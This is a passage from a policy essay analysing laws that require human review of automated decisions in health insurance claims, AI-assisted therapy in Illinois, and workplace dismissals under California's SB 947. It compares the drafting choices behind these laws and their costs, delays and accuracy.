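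SB 1120 would therefore clearly prohibit insurers from doing what the former employees described, but the practice was probably already unlawful. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that he found it hard to imagine that reviews lasting seconds complied with existing state law. Cigna had used the system for more than a decade before reporters obtained its internal records, so the main problem was that nobody outside the company knew about the practice.

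SB 1120 lets regulators inspect the software, which may help, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to record what the clinician read. An insurer could display a three-line summary of each patient's history above a button marked "reviewed and considered", and the clinician might then spend ten seconds on each claim instead of one. A regulator would discover this only by asking for the computer logs.

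### What AI may do in therapy

Illinois regulates a whole service and limits what AI may do within it. Its governor signed the law on 1 August 2025, according to Ceriotti and Fowler (2025), in *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, and it took effect at once. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy, including therapy through AI on the internet. A therapist may not allow AI to:

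- "make independent therapeutic decisions";
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

AI may handle appointments, billing and insurance claims. It may also prepare therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find outside services for a client. The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the AI produces. If AI assists with a session that is recorded or transcribed, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's purpose and give consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm.

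State representative Barbara Hernandez, who backed the bill, compared AI therapy to a chatbot that imitates a doctor and diagnoses stomach pain. The press release from Illinois House Democrats (2025) that quotes her says therapists cannot use AI to make treatment plans, but the law lets AI draft a plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. A therapist who approves ten drafts in a minute would then have only nominal control, like a doctor who signs refusals in batches. The word "independent" creates a similar gap, since a machine's decision may no longer count as independent once someone approves it.

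The ban on detecting emotions has no such exception. It appears to stop a therapist from using software that reads a client's messages between sessions and warns of suicidal thoughts, even if the therapist checks every warning. The law makes no allowance for machines that help a human notice a moral decision, though these can be as useful as machines that leave the decision alone.

The law also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company might therefore market a chatbot as a self-help resource to qualify for the exemption. Whether it qualified would depend on what the chatbot did, because the law defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health.

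### Firing someone on a computer's advice

California's No Robo Bosses Act, Senate Bill 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and will apply from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a human must corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

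The employer must give the employee a written notice at the time of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result, and it must name someone to contact. On request, the employer must also describe the employee's data that the system used.

The law allows a manager to rely on "data that was collected or used to produce" the system's output, although news reports suggest that the manager will need other evidence, such as performance reviews. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing Luis because he packed 40% fewer boxes than his colleagues last month. His manager opens the scanner records, sees the same low number and confirms the decision. Luis had spent two weeks training new staff, which the scanner does not record. The manager would have learned this by interviewing Luis's supervisor, but the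 law lists such interviews only as one option.

The meaning of "primarily" matters even more. If an employer decides that the software was only one factor among several, the law requires neither corroboration nor a notice, and Luis may never learn that software was involved. The burden of proof offers some protection, but only after someone brings a case and shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it fulfilled its duties.

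Workers cannot bring that case themselves. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions of the bill gave them a right to sue, but lawmakers removed it. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and these officials can also ask a court for damages or an order against the employer.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 because of its "overly broad restrictions", according to Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and would usually have required employers to give notice before using the system, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law leaves all of this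 out, so it does not protect drivers who work for an app as contractors, although automatic suspensions of such drivers led to Uber's fine in Europe. It also exempts some federal aviation and defence work, and unions can waive it in a collective agreement that provides other protection.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, generally prevents states from applying their insurance rules to health plans that employers fund themselves. Many patients with such plans therefore lack SB 1120's protections, even if an insurer like Cigna processes their claims.

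Some politicians in Washington want to override state AI laws more widely. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California later passed new AI laws. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* quotes Governor Newsom justifying them by "the absence of federal leadership".

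### Four ways to write the rule

These laws combine four drafting choices, each of which an organisation could satisfy on paper:

| Drafting choice | Example | Evidence of real compliance | Compliance in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the profession | SB 1120 | The reviewer's licence, relevant expertise and power to approve | A qualified doctor signs refusals in batches |
| Require individual review | SB 1120 | Logs of what the reviewer opened, for how long, and how often they disagreed | The reviewer opens each file and closes it again |
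| Forbid sole reliance | SB 947 | Evidence from outside the system, gathered before the decision | A manager compares the score with the data behind it |
| Limit AI to listed tasks | Illinois therapy law | Records of what the software produced and whom it communicated with | A therapist approves AI treatment plans without reading them |

A requirement that the person belong to a named profession is the easiest to verify, because a regulator can look up a licence. It ensures that the person is able to judge the case, but they may not actually do so. Requiring individual review addresses this problem directly, but inspectors then need evidence of how the person worked. The time spent is only a rough guide, since a doctor may need two minutes for a vitamin test and an hour for a rare cancer.

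A ban on sole reliance is the weakest of the four because almost any human contribution satisfies it. SB 947 is stronger than such a ban because it also requires corroboration, and it would be stronger still if at least one piece of evidence had to come from outside the system.

Limits on which tasks AI may do are easier to enforce than the other rules, because an inspector can check what the machine did without working out what a person was thinking. If the inspector finds in the logs that a chatbot counselled a client, the therapist broke the rule, however carefully they supervised it. But lawmakers have to predict which tasks will be harmful for AI to do, and a list written in 2025 may forbid a tool that later proves safer than working without it.

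The choices work best together. For health insurance, a legislature could specify the reviewer's profession, require individual review and make insurers report how long reviews take and how often clinicians reject the software's advice. A public report showing a median review time of 1.2 seconds would have exposed PxDx without a journalist's investigation.

### Cost, delay and accuracy

Supporters of SB 1120 argued that software can be wrong in ways a clinician would recognise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1120* (2024), describes a model that a hospital trained on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients. The model recommended sending people with asthma home because they died less often than other patients in the data. Their death rate was lower because doctors automatically gave them extra care. The privacy group Oakland Privacy added that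 medical research can change faster than the software that relies on it. The experiments on hiring and lending are a reason for caution, because human reviewers in them often followed a faulty system. A doctor has a better chance than most reviewers of catching the asthma mistake, but only by looking at the patient's file.

Insurers' associations told the committee that existing law already required a competent professional and allowed patients an independent review, so new limits on who could review a case would only add costs. They objected mainly to a requirement that the reviewer work in the same or a similar specialty as the treating provider. The final law instead requires the reviewer to be competent in the clinical issues.

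Real review would still be expensive. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken Cigna's doctors 25,000 hours, equivalent to more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Muney called manual review inefficient and said that everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unnecessary care. Some of the savings may reach patients through lower premiums.

When refusing a claim is cheap, insurers refuse small claims they would otherwise pay. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that price, Cigna would have lost money by refusing these claims, and until then it had paid them. A law that makes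 insurers review each refusal properly may therefore help patients with small claims even if the reviewers never correct a mistake, because insurers will stop refusing claims that cost less to pay than to review.

Delay matters more when patients need approval before treatment. California gives insurers five business days to decide, or 72 hours when waiting would endanger the patient. If software may approve requests by itself, only the requests it would have refused must wait for a clinician, and those patients are better off waiting than being refused automatically. If a clinician must decide every request, patients with straightforward requests wait too. California's regulators could reduce the delay by stating clearly that software may approve care.

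The most serious objection is that reserving a decision for a doctor could make it less accurate, and the committee's own analysis contains evidence for this. In a test on more than 275,000 breast cancer cases, AI matched human radiologists as the second reader of scans and cut their workload by at least 30%. If software eventually judges medical necessity better than doctors do, doctors' corrections could add mistakes. SB 1120 limits this harm by letting the software advise and reserving only the decision for a doctor. When a doctor wrongly overrules a refusal, the insurer loses money, but the patient usually gets the care their own doctor recommended and is harmed only if that care is harmful.

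This defence does not work as well for SB 947. A manager can stop the software from firing Luis but can also fire a colleague whom the software rated highly, and the law does not require a second opinion on that decision. An employer who distrusts the new rules could stop using software for dismissals and return to managers' impressions. That would be fairer to workers only if the managers were less biased than the software, and SB 947 does not require anyone to compare the two.
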